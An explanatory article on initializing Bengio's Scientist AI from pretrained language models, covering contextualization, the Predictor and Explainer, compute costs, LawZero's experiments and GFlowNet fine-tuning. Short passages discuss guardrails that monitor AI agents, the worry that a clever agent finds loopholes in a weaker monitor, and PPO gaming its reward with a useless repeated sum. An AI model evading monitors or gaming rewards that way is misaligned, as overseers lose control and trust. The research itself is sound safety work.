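# Starting latent-variable world models from pretrained language models

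## Language models, hidden explanations and the Scientist AI design

A latent-variable world model explains its data by inferring facts that the data do not state. When the data are human writing, those facts include whether the writers were right, what they believed and why they wrote. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues have proposed a system of this kind, Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It would need a thorough command of ordinary language, which large language models already have, so engineers could build it by retraining one. It is less clear whether they should, because a language model learns language by imitating the people who wrote its training text.

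### What a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a text a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token in view of the tokens before it. For a text of three words, each of them one token, and with the upright bar read as "given", this comes to:

$$p(\text{the cat slept}) = p(\text{the}) \times p(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times p(\text{slept} \mid \text{the cat})$$

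During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting network, called a base model, can generate fluent text by sampling one token at a time. Developers usually train it further with example answers, human ratings or rewards for completing tasks. This produces a post-trained model, such as a chat assistant.

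Unwanted goals can enter during pretraining or during later training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, hold that a network trained only to model the distribution of human text has no goal of its own, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning typically supply one. They do not conclude that base models are harmless. People write with purposes, and a swindler and a chemist will continue the same opening sentence differently. To predict both well, a network has to infer from the preceding words who is probably writing and what that person wants. The prompt therefore evokes a persona, and the continuation reflects the persona's mistakes and aims as well as its vocabulary.

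Asking a language model for honesty does not solve this problem, because it only changes the probability of a false answer. As Bengio and colleagues point out, some people who are told to state only truths still lie or make mistakes, so a faithful model of human text will sometimes follow such an instruction with a falsehood.

This reflects the difference between the probability that a sentence will appear in a text and the probability that it is true. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, illustrates the difference in *The Case for Scientist AI* with the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". A language model can estimate how likely those words are to follow a given text. A long-winded paraphrase would get a much lower probability, although it is true in the same circumstances. The Scientist AI should return the probability of rain, 0.05 in LawZero's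 illustration, regardless of the wording.

### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A latent variable is a quantity that does not appear in the data and that one has to infer from them. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give a small example made of three sentences. The first, X, is "The cat was hungry." The last, Y, is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The middle sentence Z is missing, and the task is to find out what it might have been. Bayes' rule ranks the candidates:

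$$p(Z \mid X, Y) \propto p(Z \mid X)\; p(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The prior, p(Z | X), is the probability of an explanation before one has looked at Y. The likelihood, p(Y | X, Z), measures how strongly the explanation would lead one to expect Y. Their product, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible Z, is the posterior, the probability of the explanation given both X and Y. "She ate a mouse" has a high prior and a high likelihood. "She watched a bird" is an ordinary thing for a hungry cat to do, but its likelihood is low because it would leave her hungry. "A vet sedated her and fed her through a tube" has a high likelihood, but it happens so rarely that its posterior is low.

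Finding the posterior probability of an explanation is hard because it requires a sum over all the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet if it rains is easy to give, but the probability that it rained if the grass is wet depends on weighing rain against snow, sleet, sprinklers and whatever else might have wetted it. When the candidate explanations are sentences, there are too many for any computer to list. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods, moves from candidate to candidate and visits the probable ones more often, but it has to start again for each new question and can be very slow. An amortized sampler shifts this computation to training. A network learns once to draw explanations with roughly their posterior probabilities, and each new question then takes little more computation than generating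 some text. Hu and colleagues built such a sampler by fine-tuning a pretrained language model with an objective that rewards producing each explanation with probability proportional to its score.

Their work also takes the score from a language model, using the probability the model gives to X, Z and Y as one continuous text. The sampler therefore finds sentences that could plausibly have appeared between X and Y in human writing. This is enough for a story about a cat, but it is the wrong quantity for judging whether a medicine works, since a popular falsehood can be a very plausible middle sentence. Scientist AI uses the same rule of inference but applies it to the truth of statements, and most of the design exists to make that change possible.

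### The parts of the design

The 2025 proposal had two components, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. The prior favours theories with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory whose description is ten bits longer than its rival's starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability and must fit the data better to become equally probable. A formal paper from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a pipeline that begins with the data and then trains two cooperating models, the Predictor and the Explainer.

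Data preparation is called contextualization, though Bengio (2025) still called it the "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published in November 2025. Contextualization sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven theorems go into factual syntax, which marks a statement as true of the world. Everything else, including tweets and the claims in scientific papers, becomes a communication act, which records that a certain person or organization said something, along with the source, place and date. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. After contextualization, every record should be true, even if what it reports someone saying is a lie.

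Factual syntax also expresses hypotheses, which are statements about the world whose truth nobody has observed. These hypotheses are the latent variables, and the whole scheme depends on expressing them this way. A user who wants to know what is true, rather than what somebody would say, phrases the question in this syntax.

The distinction between factual records and communication acts is less clear than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues restrict factual records to measurements, computations and proofs, and say that scientific theories which reach the system as text count as communication acts. But their own example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which most people would call a well-supported theory. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but does not give an algorithm, so whoever writes one will have to decide many cases like this.

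The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a single number, Q(y | x). Its target is the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the contextualized dataset of n records. The target can itself be mistaken, if the records are few or the prior is bad, and Q only approximates it. What the designers want is that nothing besides evidence and prior should move the number. They therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what happens in the world after somebody uses the Predictor's outputs. On this they build a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. Separate code decides whether to release an answer, and withholds it if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm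 too far.

The Explainer is an amortized sampler. Given a question, it proposes a few latent statements that might be relevant to the answer, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the Explainer might generate the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor can assess each step, and a good sketch justifies more confidence than a direct guess would. The system can draw several sets of statements and average the resulting probabilities.

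During training, whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the Explainer must also propose "x is true" as a possible explanation, alongside any others it finds. Bengio said in his talk that this is necessary because too few records are known to be true to teach the network much about factual syntax. Including this explanation forces the Predictor to estimate whether each claim it encounters is true, even in fields where almost none of the data is verified fact.

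### A post saying that the Earth is flat

When a language model is pretrained on a forum post that says "The Earth is flat," the training step makes "flat" somewhat more probable after "The Earth is" in contexts with a similar forum, tone and earlier messages. Textbooks and encyclopedias make "round" more probable in their own contexts. A good base model therefore continues a geography lesson with a round Earth and a thread among flat-Earth believers with a flat one, and both are correct predictions of the text. Its weights may well encode enough about the planet to determine its shape, but pretraining directly scores only the prediction of the next token, which in the thread is "flat". A post-trained assistant will normally tell a user that the Earth is round, because its developers have trained it to give such answers.

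Contextualization would turn the same post into something like "User N wrote on forum F on 3 March 2025: 'The Earth is flat.'" That statement is true whatever the shape of the Earth. The Explainer then has to propose "The Earth is flat" as one possible cause of the post. It might also propose that N sincerely believes the claim, is joking, or belongs to a community whose members repeat it to each other. The 2026 paper's own example comes from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, where the Society claims that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared.

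Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the data put the chance that the Earth is flat at one in a billion, and that such a post would be three times as likely if it were. The factor is small because people evidently write these posts on a round Earth too. The Predictor should then multiply the odds by three, giving three in a billion, which is still negligible. A satellite measurement of the Earth's curvature would be far stronger evidence, because the result we observe would be very unlikely on a flat Earth.

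The other explanations matter as much as the forced one. If the Predictor treated twenty such posts as independent evidence, it would triple the odds of a flat Earth twenty times, a factor of about 3.5 billion, and a flat Earth would come out as probable. If the latent statements include the existence of a community of believers, that explains all twenty posts, and a twenty-first adds almost no evidence. The Predictor should then return a probability near one for the statement that a member of forum F would write that the Earth is flat, and a probability near zero for the statement that the Earth is flat. A base model has only its next-token distribution for assessing both statements.

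The design works only if the Predictor learns to read "The Earth is flat", written in factual syntax, as an English speaker would, and does not drift into reading it as a claim that people say the Earth is flat. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the right meaning because one fact about the world can explain measurements, paraphrases and claims from many sources at once, but they list this among their assumptions and call for tests of it. When asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio named this one. He had arguments that the meanings of latent statements would not drift, but could not rule it out completely. He suggested checking those meanings against a normal language model as a safeguard.

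Starting the Predictor from an existing language model would avoid the expense of pretraining a large network, and existing models already handle the paraphrases, implications and contradictions on which the Predictor would depend. The 2025 proposal therefore called for fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses in the short term. In the long term, it called for training from scratch, partly to avoid the tendency to imitate humans. The 2026 paper does not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, though Bengio and colleagues grant that experiments which do so could be informative.

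Training can start from random weights or from the weights of an earlier model, a choice called the initialization. If the weights come from a pretrained language model, the system may be trained on the flat-Earth post twice, first as words to reproduce and later as a record to explain. The design was meant to avoid imitating authors, but the way to build it that takes the least compute starts from a network trained to imitate them. Researchers still need to determine whether the later training replaces that imitation or leaves it in the weights, where it could resurface when someone asks what is true.

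## The case for starting from an existing language model

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed with a guess by the host, Rob Wiblin, that today's language models already represent what is true, because this helps them predict text, and that the distortion comes later, when they produce an answer. He thinks these models lack a language in which a user can ask about those beliefs. The main job of the verified facts in Scientist AI is to teach that language. For example, a proven theorem shows the network what a statement in factual syntax looks like, and the network can then use the same form for claims about politics, even though the theorem contains no information about politics. If Bengio is right, an existing model already contains much of the knowledge, so a developer who starts from one mostly has to teach it a notation and a way of reasoning about sources.

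Bengio also worries about time, so he wants a research plan that produces something usable even if events cut it short. The early systems would probably not meet all the conditions of his safety theorem, and a fine-tuned model certainly would not, but he thinks they could still improve on the monitors that companies now use on their AI agents.

### What the new system would inherit

Suppose the contextualized data include a report from 1750 in which a ship's surgeon says that sailors with bleeding gums recovered after he gave them lemons. The Explainer might propose "The sailors had scurvy", "Lemons contain something that cures scurvy" or "The surgeon exaggerated his success". The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and how probable the surgeon's report would be if the statement were true. A good base model can already do much of this. It has learned to associate bleeding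 gums with scurvy, has learned a fair amount about citrus fruit and about surgeons who exaggerate their success, and can express a conjecture in a grammatical sentence.

A network with random weights can do none of this, which would cause problems first in the Explainer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, nearly all of them gibberish. An amortized sampler learns from the scores of candidate explanations, and a random network would practically never produce a candidate worth scoring. Anyone who trains from scratch therefore has to either teach the network to write before it can explain anything or supply it with explanations from elsewhere.

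The most important thing the Predictor inherits from an existing language model is the meaning of words. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantees depend on a contextualized dataset large enough for factual statements to keep their intended meaning in subjects where the data contain few verified facts. A network trained from scratch would also have to learn English from that dataset, whereas an existing model has already learned it, along with whatever habits of authorship it acquired in training.

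### What fine-tuning would save

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run by counting six operations for every parameter (that is, every weight) and every token. Two of the six go into the prediction, as a multiplication and an addition, and the other four into working out how to correct the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, this gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 9.6 \times 10^{22}$$

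operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 20 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁰, or 1% as many.

Those figures describe ordinary next-token training. Scientist AI has to do more with each record, because the Explainer proposes explanations and both networks learn from them. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the two networks are the same size, that the Explainer draws K explanations for every record, and that each explanation is as long as the record. Reading the record and writing the explanations costs two operations per parameter for each of (1 + K) stretches of text. The Predictor then trains on K pairs of record and explanation at six operations per parameter and token, which comes to 12K for each token of the record, and the Explainer trains on the same pairs for another 12K. Dividing by the six operations of ordinary training gives the factor by which the cost rises:

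$$\frac{2(1+K) + 12K + 12K}{6} = \frac{1 + 13K}{3}$$

One explanation per record multiplies the cost by almost 5, and four multiply it by almost 18. The table applies the factor for four explanations to the 8-billion-parameter model and to a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters. The dollar figures assume chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations, ordinary training | Operations, four explanations per record | Cost with four explanations |
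|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |
| 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 20 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² | $24,000 |
| 400 billion parameters, from scratch | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | $880 million |
| 400 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 150 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $8.8 million |

Fine-tuning still takes a hundredth of the computation of training from scratch, but both amounts are much larger. Fine-tuning with four explanations takes less than a fifth of the computation of an ordinary pretraining run, while training from scratch can take nearly eighteen times as much as such a run.

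These numbers are rough. They would be lower if the program processed each record once and shared the result among its explanations, or if the explanations were short. The only explanation the design requires, "The claim is true", can be very short. The numbers may also be too low, because the rule of six does not account for chips usually being less efficient at generating text token by token than at processing existing text. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model, since the architecture and the optimization methods carry over. That seems plausible only if the explanations are few and short, or if the system generates them for a small part of the data.

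Contextualization, which labels who said what, when and where, also takes compute. Wiblin suggested that language models could do this labelling, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. If an 8-billion-parameter model reads 2 trillion tokens and writes out a version of about the same length, it performs roughly 6.4 × 10²² operations, two thirds as many as an ordinary pretraining run. Fine-tuning on 1% of the text also needs only 1% of the rewriting.

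At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and Bengio expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. On the assumptions in the table, $35 million would pay for training several small models from scratch or fine-tuning a large one, but it is far too little to train a large one from scratch. Bengio speaks of billions for a full-scale model.

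How much this matters depends on how capable a guardrail has to be. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that when LawZero launched in 2025, Bengio said a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It also reported that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system. In the 2026 interview, Bengio thought a guardrail could manage with less computation because it specializes in predicting harm, but he warned that a clever agent might find loopholes in a weaker monitor. If a guardrail has to keep pace with the best agents, an organization of LawZero's size can hardly build one without starting from somebody else's model.

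### How much a pretrained network helps

The 99% saving assumes that 20 billion tokens are enough. Nobody has measured this for Scientist AI, but researchers have studied how much earlier training helps with a new task.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took language models pretrained on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only code. They measured the benefit as the amount of extra code that a fresh model would have needed to reach the same loss. When code was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed a simple law,

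$$D_T \propto D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{\,0.38}$$

where D_F is the amount of code used for fine-tuning and N the number of parameters. A model ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much out of its pretraining. Ten times as much code raises the benefit only by a factor of 1.5, so pretraining counts for less and less beside the new data. For small models with plenty of code it even became a handicap, and the fresh models did better. Reuse is therefore most attractive for a large model with little new data, which is also where training from scratch is least affordable. The exponents belong to Python, however, and might be quite different for contextualized English.

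A pretrained network can also fit the new data well but generalize badly. Ash and Adams (2020) showed this with image classifiers in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. Networks trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it fitted the training images about as well as networks that had started from random weights, but were less accurate on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding a little random noise before the second stage removed much of the disadvantage. This is a reason to check for the effect but not to expect it, because image classifiers trained twice on the same task differ greatly from language models, which routinely do better after pretraining.

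*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a similar split in small language models learning arithmetic. The training problems contained no zeros except as the last digit of some answers, as in 4 + 6 = 10, while the test problems did contain zeros. The paper compares four networks over 50,000 training steps of 64 problems each: a small transformer, an untrained network the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), and two networks of that size pretrained on filtered and unfiltered web text, respectively. Pretraining helped with the training problems. The network pretrained on unfiltered text had the lowest training loss throughout, followed by the one pretrained on filtered text, the untrained one and the small transformer. None of the four learned to handle zero, and their test accuracy showed no sign of improving as the training loss fell.

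The Predictor faces a comparable gap. The verified facts in its training data would come mainly from mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, but it would have to answer in factual syntax about people's motives or the effects of a policy. A low training loss would not show that it could do this. The comparison is limited because these networks are tiny by current standards, and because Scientist AI is meant to fill the gap by making the Explainer propose factual statements in every field. Even so, tests of a fine-tuned Predictor should use subjects for which its training data contained few or no verified facts.

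### LawZero's two experiments

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, which would produce something like an Explainer. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay otherwise sceptical of the programme, tentatively interprets this as training a model to foresee what might go wrong with a user's request, and welcomes it as useful in practice. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio's plan had expanded to fine-tuning a model with the whole Scientist AI objective, so that it would also estimate probabilities.

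He described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train small models, with less than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data. It would compare each with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the same underlying text. This limits which models it can use for comparison, because many developers release their weights without their training data. Since the size and text would be the same, a difference in honesty or capability could reasonably be attributed to the new method.

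The other experiment would start from a large existing model, preferably a base model, and continue its training with the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data. The network would learn to predict records of past events from earlier information, without reinforcement learning. This is harder to do cleanly with an existing model, because its pretraining data may already include the outcomes of those events. To test whether the model can infer outcomes and not just recall them, the experimenters would need events from after its pretraining data ends.

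During fine-tuning, LawZero would repeatedly test the model on deception benchmarks and plot the results against the amount of training. Bengio hopes the curve will show steadily more honest behaviour with no loss of capability. He thinks such a result might persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a full-scale model trained from scratch, which would have the guarantee that the fine-tuned one lacks.

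A rising curve would be good news, but it wouldn't show that the new objective was responsible, because almost any further training on careful, well-sourced text might make a model somewhat more honest. To isolate the objective's effect, LawZero would need to fine-tune a second copy of the same starting model on the same documents with the ordinary next-token objective. The curve could also shift depending on how the tests are adapted to the Predictor, since many deception benchmarks score what an assistant writes or does, whereas the Predictor returns a probability.

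This experiment would also provide only limited evidence for the investment it is supposed to justify. A fine-tuned model might perform well because of knowledge from ordinary pretraining, so its success would be little evidence that the new objective can teach a network that knowledge from scratch. If it performed badly, defenders of the design could blame the inherited weights. The small models would partly address this problem, since they learn everything under the new objective, but 10 billion parameters may be too few to show how the method behaves at the scale of the best current systems.

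In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from either experiment. It listed three works: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and a study of whether language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations. That study used existing models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and did not test the Scientist AI objective. The page omitted the July 2026 safety paper, so LawZero may well have other unlisted work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

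Bengio told 80,000 Hours about one early finding that complicates the second experiment. When his team fine-tuned open-weight models even slightly, on any data, the models' benchmark scores fell. He takes this to mean that most of these models "cheat", in that their developers have probably fitted them too closely to well-known tests, so a small change to the weights removes an advantage that didn't reflect real capability. Such a fall would make the Scientist AI objective appear to reduce capability when it did not. Bengio was confident that his team could find a way around the problem.

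He may be right about the cause, but fine-tuning can also do real damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found that longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to any later change. The effects of fine-tuning can also be mixed. FirstPrinciples, a research organization, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on examples of reasoning that included explicit self-checks, and reported slight gains on some tasks and small drops on others.

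Test questions written after the model's release, and as difficult as the published ones, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If fine-tuning lowers the score only on the published questions, the original score was probably inflated and the model has lost little. If it lowers the scores on both sets by a similar amount, the model has lost some real ability, and LawZero might do better to start from an earlier checkpoint, even one with a lower benchmark score.

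## Fine-tuning a language model to sample hidden explanations

In 2023, Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, built a working predecessor of the Explainer by using one copy of a pretrained language model to train another. The first copy stayed frozen and scored possible explanations, while the second learned to write them. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and training changed only 80 million weights added to the second copy.

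### Why a hidden sentence is hard to sample

In the story of the hungry cat, X is the opening sentence, Y the ending and Z the missing middle. If p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to a text, the posterior is

$$p_{LM}(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p_{LM}(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p_{LM}(XZ'Y)}$$

where XZY means the three pieces joined into one text. The model can compute the numerator by reading the whole story once, but the denominator is the familiar sum over every possible explanation, which is out of reach.

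A second difficulty is that a language model writes from left to right. Choosing the first word of Z correctly requires the total posterior probability of all the sentences that begin with "She", compared with those that begin with "A". Pretraining trains the model to estimate how often "She" follows "The cat was hungry", but not how often it does so in stories that end with a sleepy, well-fed cat. Computing that would again require a sum over all the ways to finish the sentence.

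Hu and colleagues therefore use the numerator alone as a score, or reward:

$$R(Z) = p_{LM}(XZY)$$

They train the second copy, the sampler q, until it writes each Z with probability proportional to R(Z). Since the denominator is the same for every Z, a sampler that does this draws from the posterior without anyone computing the sum. Networks trained to sample in proportion to a score are called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets.

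### The loss, worked by hand

Imagine that the sampler is already correct. It then writes a text and stops with probability R divided by the unknown total. Take two texts, one of which continues the other. The ratio of their probabilities must equal the ratio of their scores, and in that ratio the unknown total cancels. The loss measures how far the sampler is from satisfying this condition, for every pair of stopping points in an explanation:

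$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i<j} \left( \log \frac{w_{i+1} \cdots w_j \, s_j \,/\, s_i}{R_j \,/\, R_i} \right)^2$$

Here i and j are two stopping points in the explanation, with i before j. They range from 0 (an empty text) to the full number of tokens. Rᵢ is the score of the explanation if it stops after i tokens, sᵢ is the sampler's probability of stopping there, and wₖ is the sampler's probability of writing token k after the earlier ones. The numerator is the ratio of the sampler's probabilities for the longer and the shorter text, since the tokens they share cancel. The denominator is the ratio of their scores. When the sampler is right, the fraction equals one, so its logarithm is zero and the pair adds nothing to the loss. Squaring the logarithm penalizes a fraction that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same factor.

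Suppose the cat's sleepiness has only three possible explanations, each at most two tokens long: an empty one, "She" and "She ate", with scores of 1, 1 and 8. Only the ratios between these scores affect the loss. An untrained sampler is equally likely to stop or continue at each step, and must stop after "ate". It therefore produces the empty explanation half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

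| Shorter text | Longer text | Ratio of the sampler's probabilities | Ratio of the scores | Fraction inside the logarithm | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | She | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| She | She ate | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 4.32 |
| (empty) | She ate | 0.5 | 8 | 1/16 | 7.69 |

The loss is about 12.5, mostly from the pairs involving "She ate", which the sampler writes far too rarely. Training reduces the loss by making the sampler stop less often. The loss reaches zero when the sampler stops immediately with probability 0.1 and, if it writes "She", stops there with probability 1/9. The three texts then appear 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, in proportion to their scores.

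### Where the training texts come from

A perfect sampler has zero loss on every text, so training can be off-policy, meaning it can use texts that the sampler did not write. Hu and colleagues mix explanations from three sources in each batch. Some come from the current sampler. Others come from a tempered version of it, made by raising its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. Unlikely tokens become more common when the temperature T is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1. In the story task, T ranged from 0.5 to 2. The remaining explanations come from a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples. For classifying film reviews, the buffer kept the best-scoring explanations and dropped weaker ones as training went on.

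The experimenters can also put good explanations into the buffer before training begins. This turned out to matter a great deal.

The sampler takes both X and Y as input when it fills in a story, because the ending is known. For a new question it has only X, so it draws several explanations from X alone, and the frozen model predicts an answer from each. The final answer is a vote or an average over these predictions.

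### Refitting the model to its explanations

Training the sampler changes how well it finds explanations to which the frozen model assigns high probability, but it does not make those probabilities more accurate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not correct errors in the model's knowledge.

Expectation-maximization can change the language model's knowledge as well, by alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, the sampler draws explanations for each pair of X and Y in the data. In the maximization step, ordinary next-token training raises the language model's probability for X, the sampled Z and Y as a single text. If the sampler explains the sleepy cat with a mouse in 80% of its draws, 80% of the training copies of that story contain the mouse. This training changes the scores, so the sampler needs more training, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to raise the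 total probability of the observed data, summed over all explanations, which cannot be computed directly.

With exact posterior samples, a successful maximization step never lowers that total. An amortized sampler's samples are approximate, so the guarantee is too. Scientist AI would divide the work between Explainer and Predictor in a similar way, although the Predictor is meant to learn whether statements are true rather than whether they read well.

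### Four experiments

The simplest test had no hidden text. Hu and colleagues asked a version of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. It strongly favoured certain numbers, and its divergence from an even distribution was 3.37, where zero means a perfect match. If that figure is in natural-logarithm units, the model was about as predictable as someone picking from only three or four numbers. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the divergence to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵.

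In the second test, GPT-J classified passages about films as objective or subjective after training on ten labelled examples. Given a passage, the sampler completed the phrase "This review is …" with a reason of at most five tokens, which the frozen model used to predict the label. A vote across the predictions from ten sampled reasons determined the final label. This gave 71.4% accuracy, which one maximization step raised to 75.2%, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning on the same ten labels. The sampler alone lost its advantage with 50 labels, reaching 87.7% against 89.7% for supervised fine-tuning. With 20 labels, the maximization step lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 78.7%.

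The reasons were less impressive than the scores. For subjective passages, the most common reason was that the review was "about a movie review", and the next most common was that it was "about the movie experience". The first hardly explains anything. It helped because it raised the probability that the frozen model gave to the word "subjective", and the reward depends only on that probability.

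The arithmetic test used sums such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. The model could call a calculator, but the calculator handled only two numbers at a time, so the hidden text Z was a chain of small steps. Hu and colleagues trained the model on sums of three or four numbers, placing 50 worked solutions in the replay buffer and supplying another 1,000 questions with answers but no working. The table includes results for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the average reward of a model's outputs.

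| Numbers in the sum | 20 worked examples in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.5% | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| 5 (longer than any in training) | 10.5% | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

In the last experiment, the task was to fill in the fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. None of the pretrained models the team tried gave plausible stories a high probability, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the full set of training stories. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the results from 1 to 5. Prompting scored 2.4, supervised fine-tuning 2.7, the sampler 3.4 and the original human sentences 4.3.

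In one story, Randy is lonely after separating from his wife Vera and ends up happy with a decision he has made. He gets a puppy in the original. In the sampler's versions, he gets a dog for his family, phones Vera, or, less plausibly, wants to sit in a room alone.

### Why maximizing the reward collapses

Suppose three explanations of an event have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A sampler that maximizes its average score should write the first one every time. This may be harmless for a chatbot that needs one good answer, but a system that reports probabilities would miss the other two explanations, which together have a 40% probability.

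PPO failed in a different way when GPT-J was trained to generate random numbers. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers but barely changed the model's preferences among them, because every valid number earned the same reward. A model that writes only valid numbers then gets the highest possible average reward, however uneven its choices are.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as Hu and colleagues did in their PPO runs. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is a spread-out distribution. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, write it as the original model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is a posterior with the original model as its prior. PPO can still miss this optimum because it learns from fresh samples from the model being trained. Once that model has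 nearly stopped producing some kind of answer, the samples provide almost no information about that answer's reward.

A GFlowNet loss alone does not solve this problem. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove that a closely related loss has the same expected gradient as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes a sampler heavily for writing improbable texts but only lightly for leaving out probable ones. The proof assumes that the samples come from the current sampler, so training needs other samples, such as those in the replay buffer, to keep the sampler from forgetting answers.

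Sampling in proportion to a score is only as good as the score, which here was one model's estimate of what people would write. The arithmetic results show this more clearly than Hu and colleagues' discussion of them does. For the question 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO learned to repeat the sum without calling the calculator. The frozen model gave this useless text a log-score of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for a correct solution, which makes its score about 11,000 times as high. Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution, but a sampler that matched it exactly would have written the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct solution. Much of the success must therefore have come from the 50 solutions in the buffer and from the sampler not having fully learned its target.

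### Longer texts and faster training

The hidden texts in these experiments were short, and the models are small by current standards. Later work has taken the same ideas to longer reasoning and, in some cases, to larger models. Much of it replaces the comparison of all pairs of stopping points with a simpler loss called trajectory balance, which checks only the finished text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB} = \big(\log C(X) + \log q(Z \mid X) - \log R(Z)\big)^2$$

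C(X) is an estimate of the total score of all possible texts. A small network can learn it during training, or it can be recalculated from each group of samples.

Bartoldson and colleagues used trajectory balance to separate the search from the learning. Several processors search by writing answers with slightly outdated copies of the model and putting them into a shared buffer, while another processor trains the model on its contents, so no processor has to wait for the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with about a billion parameters trained almost 50 times as fast as with VinePPO, the only rival method of comparable accuracy. Compared with a method already designed for speed, training was 1.5 times as fast and accuracy was 1.8% higher.

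With this loss, a model can learn from old samples, but it evidently learns better with a good supply of recent ones. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries was 0.67 when 40% of the training queries' samples came from the latest batch, 0.82 at 50%, and 0.80 at 60%.

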